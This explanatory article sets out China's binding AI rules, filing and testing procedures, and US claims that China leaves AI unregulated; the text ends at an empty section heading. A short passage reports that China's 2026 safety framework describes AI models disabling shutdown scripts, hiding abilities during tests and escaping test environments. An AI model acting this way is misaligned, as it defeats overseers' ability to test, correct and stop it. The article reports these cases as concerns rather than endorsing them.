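# The misconception that China has no AI regulation

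## What the claim says and who makes it

In American debates about artificial intelligence (AI), politicians, executives and commentators often say or imply that China leaves AI unregulated. Taken literally, the claim is false. Companies in China have had to follow national rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022, on synthetic media and generative AI since 2023, and on labelling AI-generated content since 2025. The claim has some basis, though, because China has no comprehensive AI law, its rules centre on content and on services open to the public, and some critics call the enforcement lax.

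### The regulator and the ranks of its rules

Most of these rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. According to *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the CAC leads AI rulemaking and enforcement and coordinates the other agencies involved.

Chinese AI policy appears in four kinds of text, which differ in force. Laws rank highest, and only the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its standing committee can pass them. Departmental rules, which come from ministries and agencies such as the CAC, rank below laws, but companies must still obey them. Their titles usually contain the word "measures" or "provisions". Technical standards detail how to meet a requirement. Some national standards are mandatory and others are only recommended, although a recommended standard can matter a great deal once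 a regulator uses it to judge companies. Policy documents, such as the government's 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, set goals for officials and place no obligations on companies. In *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, the Beijing lawyer Liang Ding (2025) describes the 2017 plan as setting out national goals and pathways, but discusses it under the heading of China's legal framework for AI.

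Statutes passed by the national legislature, the highest rank of Chinese law, contain little about AI. In 2025 the legislature added Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law, which commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. The article contains no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Members of the legislature proposed a full AI law in June 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 both mention AI legislation, but no official draft has appeared. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, presents the lack of a full law as part of a method in which regulators introduce a targeted rule when a particular use of AI starts to cause public concern.

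Anyone who looks for a Chinese counterpart to the European Union's AI Act, a single statute covering the whole field, will not find one. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* instead lists specific laws, regulations and mandatory standards that impose binding duties, each covering a different type of AI technology or service.

### Three readings

"China doesn't regulate AI" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may leave another standing.

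- **China has no binding AI rules.** This is the plain sense of the words, and the legal texts are enough to test it.
- **China has rules on paper that nobody enforces.** Testing this takes records of filings, removals and penalties. The doubt is a serious one: CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope*, from a Washington think tank, contrasts the common assumption of harsh enforcement with a reality it calls "spotty".
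- **China has no rules on the most severe risks of advanced AI**, such as help with biological weapons or systems that escape human control. A person can hold this view while knowing all about Chinese content rules. Military AI raises a related doubt. Cronin (2023), in *United States and China are taking opposite approaches to AI*, credited China with a "robust" system for public and commercial AI but wrote that it did not regulate military use.

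### Who says it

The clearest case is Christopher Alexander, chief operating officer of Liberty Blockchain. Fox News' *AI competition between the United States and China* reported him as saying that China "is not likely to regulate AI", so American restrictions could put the United States at a disadvantage. The words about regulation are the reporter's paraphrase, but Alexander is quoted directly as saying "They want to win, and they are willing to go to any lengths". The interview dates from 9 June 2023, according to The Western Journal's *Alarm Bells Ring as Democrats Prepare to Hand Massive Economic Advantage*. The prediction was already out of date by then, because Chinese rules on synthetic media had been in force for five months and the CAC had published draft rules on generative AI in April. The final version of those rules took effect on 15 August.

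*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), an article in Foreign Affairs, quotes Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as saying in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Schmidt had a better case than Alexander, since China's first binding AI rules did not take effect until 2022.

From 2025 on, prominent speakers have mostly implied the claim or made a narrower one. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said in 2025 that President Biden's order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'* paraphrases him as pointing to China's "fewer regulatory hurdles", which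 does not mean that China has none. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), he contrasts a possible "50 new regulations" in American states with Beijing's energy subsidies. That comparison leaves out China's AI rules.

Some other remarks sound like the claim but are about something else. The investor Kevin O'Leary was talking about permission to build data centres when he said "They don't have to deal with permitting" in Fox News' *Kevin O'Leary sounds alarm as China surges ahead on AI*. When President Trump said in July 2025 that "China's not doing it", quoted in TheWrap's *Trump Says It Is 'Not Do-able' for AI Companies to Pay*, he meant paying for all the copyrighted material used to train AI models. A December 2025 opinion piece on Fox News complained that Beijing "doesn't have 50 states arguing over rules", which is true but compatible with China having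 a single national set of rules.

The best evidence that the literal belief is common is a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. In it, James Lindsay summed up the reasoning he associates with Washington, that if America regulates "and China's not regulating AI", China will reach the finish line first. He immediately added that he did not think China was entirely hands-off. His guest, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, called the belief one of the biggest misunderstandings in the field and said China regulates AI more than Europe does. Graylin overstated the point when he said that "all models" need certification before release, since the main generative AI rules apply to services for the public.

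### A different claim about China

Many more people argue that regulation in the United States would help China win. Someone can believe this while knowing that China has rules. They may think, for example, that American rules would be worse designed or that any delay would be too harmful. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that one "peril" of regulation was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The investor Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an AI order hours before the ceremony because he did not want "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". None of the three men said in these statements what Chinese law contains, so it would be wrong to count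 them among those who say China has no rules.

The same is true of Sacks's later warning, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, that the US could lose the race if it creates an "FDA for AI", an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The argument also appears in disputes over "preemption", the proposal that federal law should override state AI laws. Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* rejects the view, which it attributes to supporters of preemption, that companies need freedom from oversight to grow fast enough to beat China.

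Some members of Congress have said the opposite of the literal claim. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said in June 2023 that China was "very much ahead of the game" on AI regulation, ahead even of Europe (Nghiem, 2023, *Senator Calls for Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). That October, Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, told a House committee that the EU and China were taking "far more draconian approaches to AI regulation" (The Washington Times, 2023). Information about China's AI regulation was therefore available to both parties in Washington within months of Alexander's interview.

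### Why the belief persists

People repeat the claim partly because it is useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors under different regulatory regimes. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing for powerful models, that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A Meta-funded group, the American Edge Project, ran advertisements on the same theme in 2025. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article draws on a paper its writer co-authored, so it argues a case. It shows that companies had a reason to repeat the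 race story, though it acknowledges that some of them believe it.

However, lobbyists of this kind rarely need to say outright that China has no AI regulation, as long as their audience doesn't ask what Chinese companies must do. Americans have also focused on a policy plan rather than the binding rules. Transformer dates the fear of losing an AI race to the 2017 plan, a policy document full of targets. The binding rules came later, piecemeal, from a regulator few Americans have heard of. Subsidies and quickly built data centres are also easier to see from abroad than a filing procedure, and they make it look as if the government puts nothing in the industry's way.

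The claim can also grow out of a belief about China's attitude to AI safety. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an August 2025 article in Time, Brian Tse described the reasoning as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" Someone who starts from that premise has little reason to check whether China has AI laws.

### The rebuttals

Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, answered with a list that included a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, a national emergency plan that lists AI safety alongside pandemics, safety assessments before generative AI services launch, and the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant products. The assessments and removals bear directly on whether rules exist and whether anyone applies them. The study session shows that leaders are concerned, but it doesn't bind any company.

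In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (The Conversation, 29 September 2026), Madeline Carr criticizes a subtler version of the mistake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then regulation, then coordination among democracies, and finally agreements with China. Carr sees a "China-shaped hole" in this account. She argues that it treats China as the difficult last member of a system still to be built, although China already has assessment, filing, technical standards and government oversight. She grants that China's mechanisms differ from Amodei's evaluators and says other countries should not simply copy them.

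Her article is also relevant to the severe risks. In September 2026 China published version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework, which covers chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and the loss of human control, and proposes continual safety evaluations and ways to intervene in an emergency. The framework shows that Chinese officials do not ignore such dangers, but it does not establish that companies have a legal duty to guard against them. Carr cites the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, which in October 2025 described an earlier version of the framework as a way to advance safety without "heavy handed regulatory interventions".

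### Does regulation cost a country the race?

Toner, Xiao and Ding gave an early answer in June 2023. They argued that American fears were overblown because Chinese developers worked under much stricter political and regulatory limits than American ones, and because Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the models could not even count to ten, since eight and nine together recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought the rules were so heavy-handed that they might hold Chinese companies back.

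The point about stricter limits still holds, but the point about the gap does not. An argument for American regulation that relied on Chinese weakness lost much of its force when the Chinese company DeepSeek caused American technology stocks to fall in early 2025. By then, as a column in the Taipei Times (2024) pointed out, the CAC had also dropped some of the most daunting requirements after hearing from industry. Chinese companies therefore never had to comply with the draft that had looked so onerous in the spring of 2023.

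In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at Carnegie, uses China's record to argue that regulation does not by itself make a country lose the AI race. He counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations in China and calls them the most extensive and burdensome in the world. Over the four years in which it introduced them, China "largely caught up" with the United States.

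That is a good reply to anyone who thinks regulation and progress cannot go together, but it is weaker evidence on how much regulation slows progress. Sheehan says the rules did not cause the progress, which he attributes largely to researchers, capital, computing power and the engineering strength of firms such as Alibaba. He also thinks the style of rulemaking helped, with narrow rules that were issued quickly and revised often, and details left to standards that companies help to write. But he reports that some companies at first waited several months for permission to release a model, and that others gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial uses. China might have caught up sooner if it had left AI unregulated over the same years, but nobody can observe that.

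Sacks put the American lead in June 2026 at "six to nine months" and said that every month counts. A wait of several months for approval would use up much of that lead if it held back research as well as release, but a laboratory can keep training its next model while a regulator examines the last one. Sheehan adds that the Chinese procedure became faster and more reasonable as officials gained experience, and that neither version of Trump's order required nearly as much of companies. The order Trump signed in June 2026 set up voluntary government testing thirty days before release. Chinese companies, which were behind by Sacks's estimate, already had to test their public chatbots before launch.

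## What the legal texts require and leave out

Chinese government agencies issued four sets of binding AI rules between December 2021 and March 2025. They cover recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes), generative AI, and the labelling of AI-generated content. The rules overlap, so a company that offers a chatbot and a personalised feed in one app has to follow all four sets.

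### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC issued the provisions on recommendation algorithms jointly with the industry and police ministries and the national market regulator, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. In *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translate Article 2 as covering algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. Because dispatch is on the list, food delivery platforms come under the same rules as news feeds and online shops.

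Article 17 requires companies to offer users either results that ignore their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Companies must also let users delete the tags used to target them. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, the company must provide an explanation. Article 21 bans "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices and other terms on the basis of a customer's habits. This would prohibit a shop from charging regular customers more because they rarely compare prices.

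Articles 18 to 20 protect particular groups. Companies may not push content to minors that could lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, or use recommendations to get them addicted to the internet. They must watch for online fraud against older people and adapt services to older people's needs, such as travel and medical care. Platforms that dispatch workers must protect the workers' pay and rest and improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay and working time. Article 20 sets no maximum shift or minimum time per delivery, so a courier given an impossible deadline can cite only a general principle against the platform.

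The same document controls speech. Article 11 requires companies to present content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, trending lists and pop-ups, while Article 14 forbids them to manipulate those lists themselves. Services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must also file their algorithms with the CAC and carry out a security assessment. An earlier draft of Article 10 barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but Toner and colleagues note that the final version does not.

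### Deep synthesis

The CAC and the same two ministries, this time without the market regulator, issued the deep synthesis provisions in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes them as a departmental rule. Deep synthesis is a broad term, and the examples in Article 23 include question-and-answer dialogue, text-to-speech, music generation, face swapping and image enhancement, according to the full translation in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies (*Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). Chatbots were therefore under binding rules before China had any rule with "generative AI" in its title.

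These provisions bind app stores, users and the companies that run the services. They also bind "technical supporters", the firms that supply the underlying technology, so a company that sells a face-swapping model to someone else's app is covered too. Article 9 requires a service to verify each user's real identity, for example through a phone or identity card number, before letting that person publish anything. Article 10 requires the service to review both users' inputs and the resulting outputs.

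If a tool can edit faces or voices, Article 14 requires the company to prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. It does not require the company to check that users have done so.

Articles 16 to 18 require companies to put a technical mark in everything their users generate or edit, and to add a conspicuous label where the result might confuse or mislead the public. They also bar anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal the mark or the label. For two and a half years, though, companies had little detail on what a label should look like or where it should go.

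### Generative AI

Seven agencies, again led by the CAC, issued the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including those provided through a programming interface. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

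Most of the duties concern what goes into a model and what comes out. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, to respect intellectual property, and to have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Article 11 forbids them to collect unnecessary personal information or to unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user. Article 4 requires effective measures against discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health, from algorithm design through to the running service. This restored, in broader form, the protection dropped from the 2022 provisions.

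Article 4 also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so it cannot use the defence that the model wrote it. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities.

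The April 2023 draft was stricter than the final text in at least two ways. It required companies to ensure that generated content was truthful and accurate, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. No company could have met that requirement, because every language model sometimes produces false statements. The final text instead requires "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, which a company can take even if its chatbot still makes mistakes. The draft also required a safety assessment for new AI products before public release, whereas Article 17 of the final measures requires one only for public-opinion services.

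### Labels, from app to platform

The labelling measures turned the brief articles of 2023 into instructions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the two ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* on 7 March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. They distinguish a visible label, which users can see or hear, from an embedded label, which sits in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the file).

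Suppose someone types a prompt into an app, downloads the resulting picture and posts it on a social platform. AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), sets out the duties of the app maker, the platform and the user. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the standard, which gives the technical details.

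**The app maker** acts first. Under Article 4, it must put a visible label on the picture and make sure the downloaded file contains it too. The standard requires the label to combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "generated" or "synthesised", and to sit at an edge or corner in characters at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side. On a picture 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the characters must be at least 54 pixels tall. Under Article 5, the app maker must also embed a label in the metadata, in a field named "AIGC". This label records that the picture is AI-generated, who provided the service, and a unique number for the picture.

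The one way to get a picture without the visible label is to ask the app maker for it under Article 9. The app maker may supply it once the service agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labeling it, and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The exception does not cover the embedded label.

The platform must check the metadata when the user uploads the picture. Article 6 then requires a notice beside the post, and its wording depends on the strength of the evidence. The standard gives each level of certainty its own value in the metadata.

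| What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers | Value in the embedded label |
|---|---|---|
| An embedded label marking the picture as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No embedded label, but the user declares that it is AI-generated | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI generation | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

In each of these cases the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, so the file records both where the picture was made and where it was posted. The platform must also give users a labelling function and remind them to declare AI content.

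**The user** must declare that the picture is AI-generated and apply the platform's label when posting it, even if the app has already labelled the file. Article 10 also forbids anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, faking or concealing labels, or providing tools for doing so.

The measures impose duties on companies, but they don't guarantee that viewers will recognise every fake, because a user who breaks the rules can still defeat much of the system. A cropped screenshot loses both the visible label and the original metadata, and if the user declares nothing, the platform can rely only on its own detection. A digital watermark in the picture might survive, but Article 5 only encourages watermarks.

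The standard also requires a video label to stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio label can be a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

### Companion services and other rules from 2026

China has since added binding rules for chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. The CAC and four other agencies issued the measures on human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa, shows that Article 2 covers services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are excluded unless they involve such interaction.

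The 2023 measures asked providers to prevent over-reliance only among minors, but the new measures protect adults too. Article 8 bans flattering users so heavily that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and Article 10 forbids companies to make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Article 13 requires the company to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm. Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors, and requires a guardian's consent for children under 14 to use any other companion service.

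In China, AI companion services must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this among the measures for users who show signs of dependence, but Article 18 applies it to all users. Companies must also stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation. Under Article 16, they need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, unless other laws or regulations provide otherwise. New companion services also need a security assessment.

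In the same spring, ten agencies issued trial measures on ethics review for AI. Latham & Watkins date them to 20 March, while *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, says they were published and took effect on 2 April. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work, and experts must also review some high-risk projects affecting human behaviour, emotions or health. The duty depends on the activity's risk, whether or not the public can use the result, so it could apply to research that the 2023 measures don't cover. The CAC also published draft rules on digital humans, the animated figures that present information or sell goods online.

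### What the texts leave out

China has no comprehensive AI law, and the legislature has yet to publish a draft of one. Lawyers at Han Kun nevertheless regard the regulatory system as largely in place. Their *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes a series of departmental rules and other regulatory documents built on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI texts all cite those three laws in their first article, so they have a legal basis even without an AI law. But China lacks a common set of duties that would apply to an AI system regardless of the product it is used in.

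The biggest gap is in Article 2 of the generative AI measures, which exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train the country's most capable model and use it internally for a year without any obligations under the measures. A company that served only foreign customers would also be exempt. The exemption matters less if the developer later releases the model, because Article 7 then applies to how the provider handled the training data. But it leaves a long period before release in which China's main rules on generative AI do not apply to the most advanced systems.

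The texts also bind companies far more than they bind the state. They impose duties on service providers, technical supporters, platforms, app stores and users. According to AGORA, the deep synthesis provisions apply mainly to the private sector. Officials must keep what they learn during inspections confidential and decide on a complete algorithm filing within 30 working days. But none of the four instruments gives citizens a way to challenge the police for using AI to watch them. That China has not restrained its own government's use of AI is a much better argument than that it has not regulated AI.

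None of the four texts explicitly mentions loss of human control or help with weapons of mass destruction, the dangers that most worry many AI safety researchers. A chatbot that gave out instructions for a biological weapon might well breach the ban on content that endangers national security. But that ban concerns what the public may see, and it would not stop a company from building a model that could produce such instructions and keeping it in-house.

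Only documents that do not bind companies address those dangers. The most detailed is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, a national standards committee, published on 14 September under the CAC's guidance. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems. It warns that AI's self-improvement may come to exceed humans' ability to predict and control it. The framework also covers the weapons misuse that Carr mentions, and its safety guidelines for developers apply to the stage that the 2023 measures exempt. On catastrophic risks, however, it only calls for research into principles that everyone could agree on.

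The framework could still influence companies. In a state television interview reproduced in *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said it was not mandatory but regulators could use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. A firm that ignored it would therefore be taking a risk.

The guidance that the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in October 2026 contains much less. The official text, in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), is about economic growth through new technology. Its item on spreading AI through industry ends with a sentence calling for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Item 15, in the version that Xinhua supplied to the business news site Yicai, has half a line calling for stronger governance of AI and biology. Both items instruct officials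 and create no duties for companies. The State Council meeting of 16 October also created no duties for companies. It told officials to assess AI risks and maintain safety, according to 祝 (2026), in *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署*.

Some senior officials want more than the existing rules. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported the speech under a subheading about technological advances "outpacing existing laws".

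## What companies must file and test before release

Filing leaves public records, so outsiders can check whether companies use the required procedures. Algorithm filing covers algorithms that recommend or generate content. Model filing covers public generative AI services that run on a company's own or adapted model. Application registration covers products that call a model someone has already filed. Many chatbot companies must complete both algorithm and model filing, which Chinese lawyers call "double filing".

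### Algorithm filing

The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms introduced this procedure for public-opinion services. Within ten working days after launch, a company must use the CAC's online system to report its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment and the information it plans to publish. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the deadline suggests officials first meant to keep a record of services already running.

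The deep synthesis rules extended the filing duty to technical supporters. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's guide *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, the service provider describes its products and their functions, while the supporter describes its plan for technical support. Baidu has filed its ERNIE model as a provider for its consumer app and website and as a supporter for its business products.

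The CAC numbers each completed filing and publishes it on the registry's website. AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with the process, says in *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* that it usually takes up to 40 working days. Bit Wise's sources described this procedure as relatively easy and largely a formality.

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records of deep synthesis algorithms and generative AI services, updated through November 2025. The CAC had counted fewer than 1,200 generative AI filings and registrations by the end of 2025, so most of the 6,000 must be deep synthesis algorithms. The full algorithm registry is larger because it also includes recommendation algorithms, which Qian left out.

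### Model filing

The text of the 2023 measures on generative AI only repeats the earlier duties of security assessment and algorithm filing, but in practice the CAC added a second, much harder procedure. According to Sabio's 2026 AppInChina guide, *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, this procedure applies when a company offers the public a generative AI service based on a model it has developed, fine-tuned or deployed itself.

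The company normally files first with the cyberspace office of the province where it is registered. It submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It must also describe the model and show where the training data came from, with licences and contracts as evidence.

Officials then question the model themselves through test accounts the company sets up. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. Sabio says filings often stall because a safeguard described in the paperwork is missing or does not work in the test version.

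Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers, who disagreed about who does the testing. Some said provincial offices test models themselves, others said these offices only forward documents to the central CAC, and some had heard that the CAC used outside agencies. Practice may differ between provinces.

Provincial offices announce successful filings on their WeChat accounts, and the CAC periodically compiles them into a national list. Once the product is live, the company must show the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product details page, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

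### Application registration

A product that directly calls a filed model, usually through a programming interface, needs only to register with the local cyberspace office. Since the model has already been filed, the office looks at the product built on it. The CAC publishes totals for these registrations alongside the filings, and the company must display its registration number in the same way as a filing number.

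### The tests behind model filing

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out how companies should carry out the security assessment for model filing. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommended one, but Sabio calls it the current technical baseline for filing. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft it.

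Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Companies need a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with minimum numbers for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
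| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, privacy or reputation | No minimum | 20 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or counselling | No minimum | 20 |

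The first group contains the risks that are most political, but it also includes terrorism and violence, which many other governments restrict. The minimums total 850 questions for the first two groups and only 280 for the other three. Companies can choose how to distribute the rest.

A company must check a sample of each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it and again afterward. It may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". People must then inspect at least 4,000 items of the training data, and at least 96% of them must be free of the listed risks. The company must also run keyword filters or classifiers (models that sort content into categories) on at least a tenth of the data, at least 98% of which must be free of those risks. The 2025 standard applies these checks separately to text, images, audio and video.

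The company draws at least 1,000 questions from its question bank and has people check the model's answers, then repeats the test with automated tools. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A separate test of refusals uses at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The company samples at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health, so a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject would fail.

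These thresholds are less strict than they look, because they apply to the sample as a whole. If a company uses the minimum number of questions on separatism, a sample of 1,000 answers would include about 25 of them, and a sample of 300 refusals about 12. A model could get all of these wrong and still pass both tests. Officials' tests may catch such a model, but the CAC does not publish its questions. The 2024 document also let a company report that it met only some of the requirements if it explained why.

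The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the national standard, doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

None of the 31 categories is specifically for catastrophic risks. The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test for any of these, and the requirements in the 2025 standard do not repeat the passage.

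### Which procedure applies

A start-up that fine-tunes an open model and offers it to the public as a chatbot must complete full model filing, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It will probably need algorithm filing as well. It has to prepare at least 3,000 test questions across the three banks. It must also explain what data went into the model, which may be difficult if the original developer won't share the details. The 2024 document allowed companies to build only on third-party models that had already been filed, which ruled out most foreign ones. The 2025 standard leaves that clause out of its requirements, but the company must still tell officials which model it used.

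A travel company whose app sends customers' questions to Alibaba's Qwen, a filed model, can normally register the app instead of completing full model filing, even if the company writes its own prompts or lets Qwen search a hotel database. The company remains responsible for filtering content, handling complaints and labelling what the app generates, and it may also have to file an algorithm. If it fine-tunes Qwen, it will probably need full model filing. If it switches to a foreign model that nobody has filed in China, it generally can't use application registration.

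A bank that uses a model only to summarise contracts for its own staff generally has nothing to file, because the 2023 measures cover services for the public. The exemption ends if the bank puts the same model in its customer app. It is less clear whether companies that sell AI only to other businesses must file. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes asked such companies for filings too.

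### How many services have filed

The CAC's first national list, in 2024, contained 117 generative AI services. The total has grown more than eightfold since then.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

The 2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which summarizes a CAC statement. The 2024 row is those totals minus the year's additions. The February figures come from Digital Policy Alert, which also reports the 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April that are added in the next row. Sabio cites the CAC for the June totals. Companies completed about 40 model filings a month in the first half of 2026, close to the 2025 average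 of 37.

The large number of filings shows that the procedures are used in practice. Private companies account for most of them, but state firms, universities, public hospitals and a few foreign companies such as Tesla have also filed. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of registry data, attributes about 22% of the generative AI tools to state-linked organisations and 0.5% to foreign companies.

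The totals are a poor measure of technical progress, though, partly because local governments pay companies to file. Qian found that dozens of cities offered between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing (about $71,500 to $715,000). Some companies may therefore file products they would not otherwise have launched, or file in whichever city pays most.

The lists also leave out failed attempts. The Chinese technology news site 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45% had been filed. Research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned a public launch, so the unfiled models cannot all be counted as refusals. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. A company could spend a year revising and retrying without appearing in any public record.

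The lists also cannot show how many companies launch without filing. Some clearly do, because the CAC targeted them in its 2026 enforcement campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. Huawei responded by adding a filing check to its app store.

The public lists also omit most updates. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry, although R1 was a major advance. The standard requires a company to repeat its own assessment after an important update, but the lists do not show whether it has done so.

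### How long companies wait

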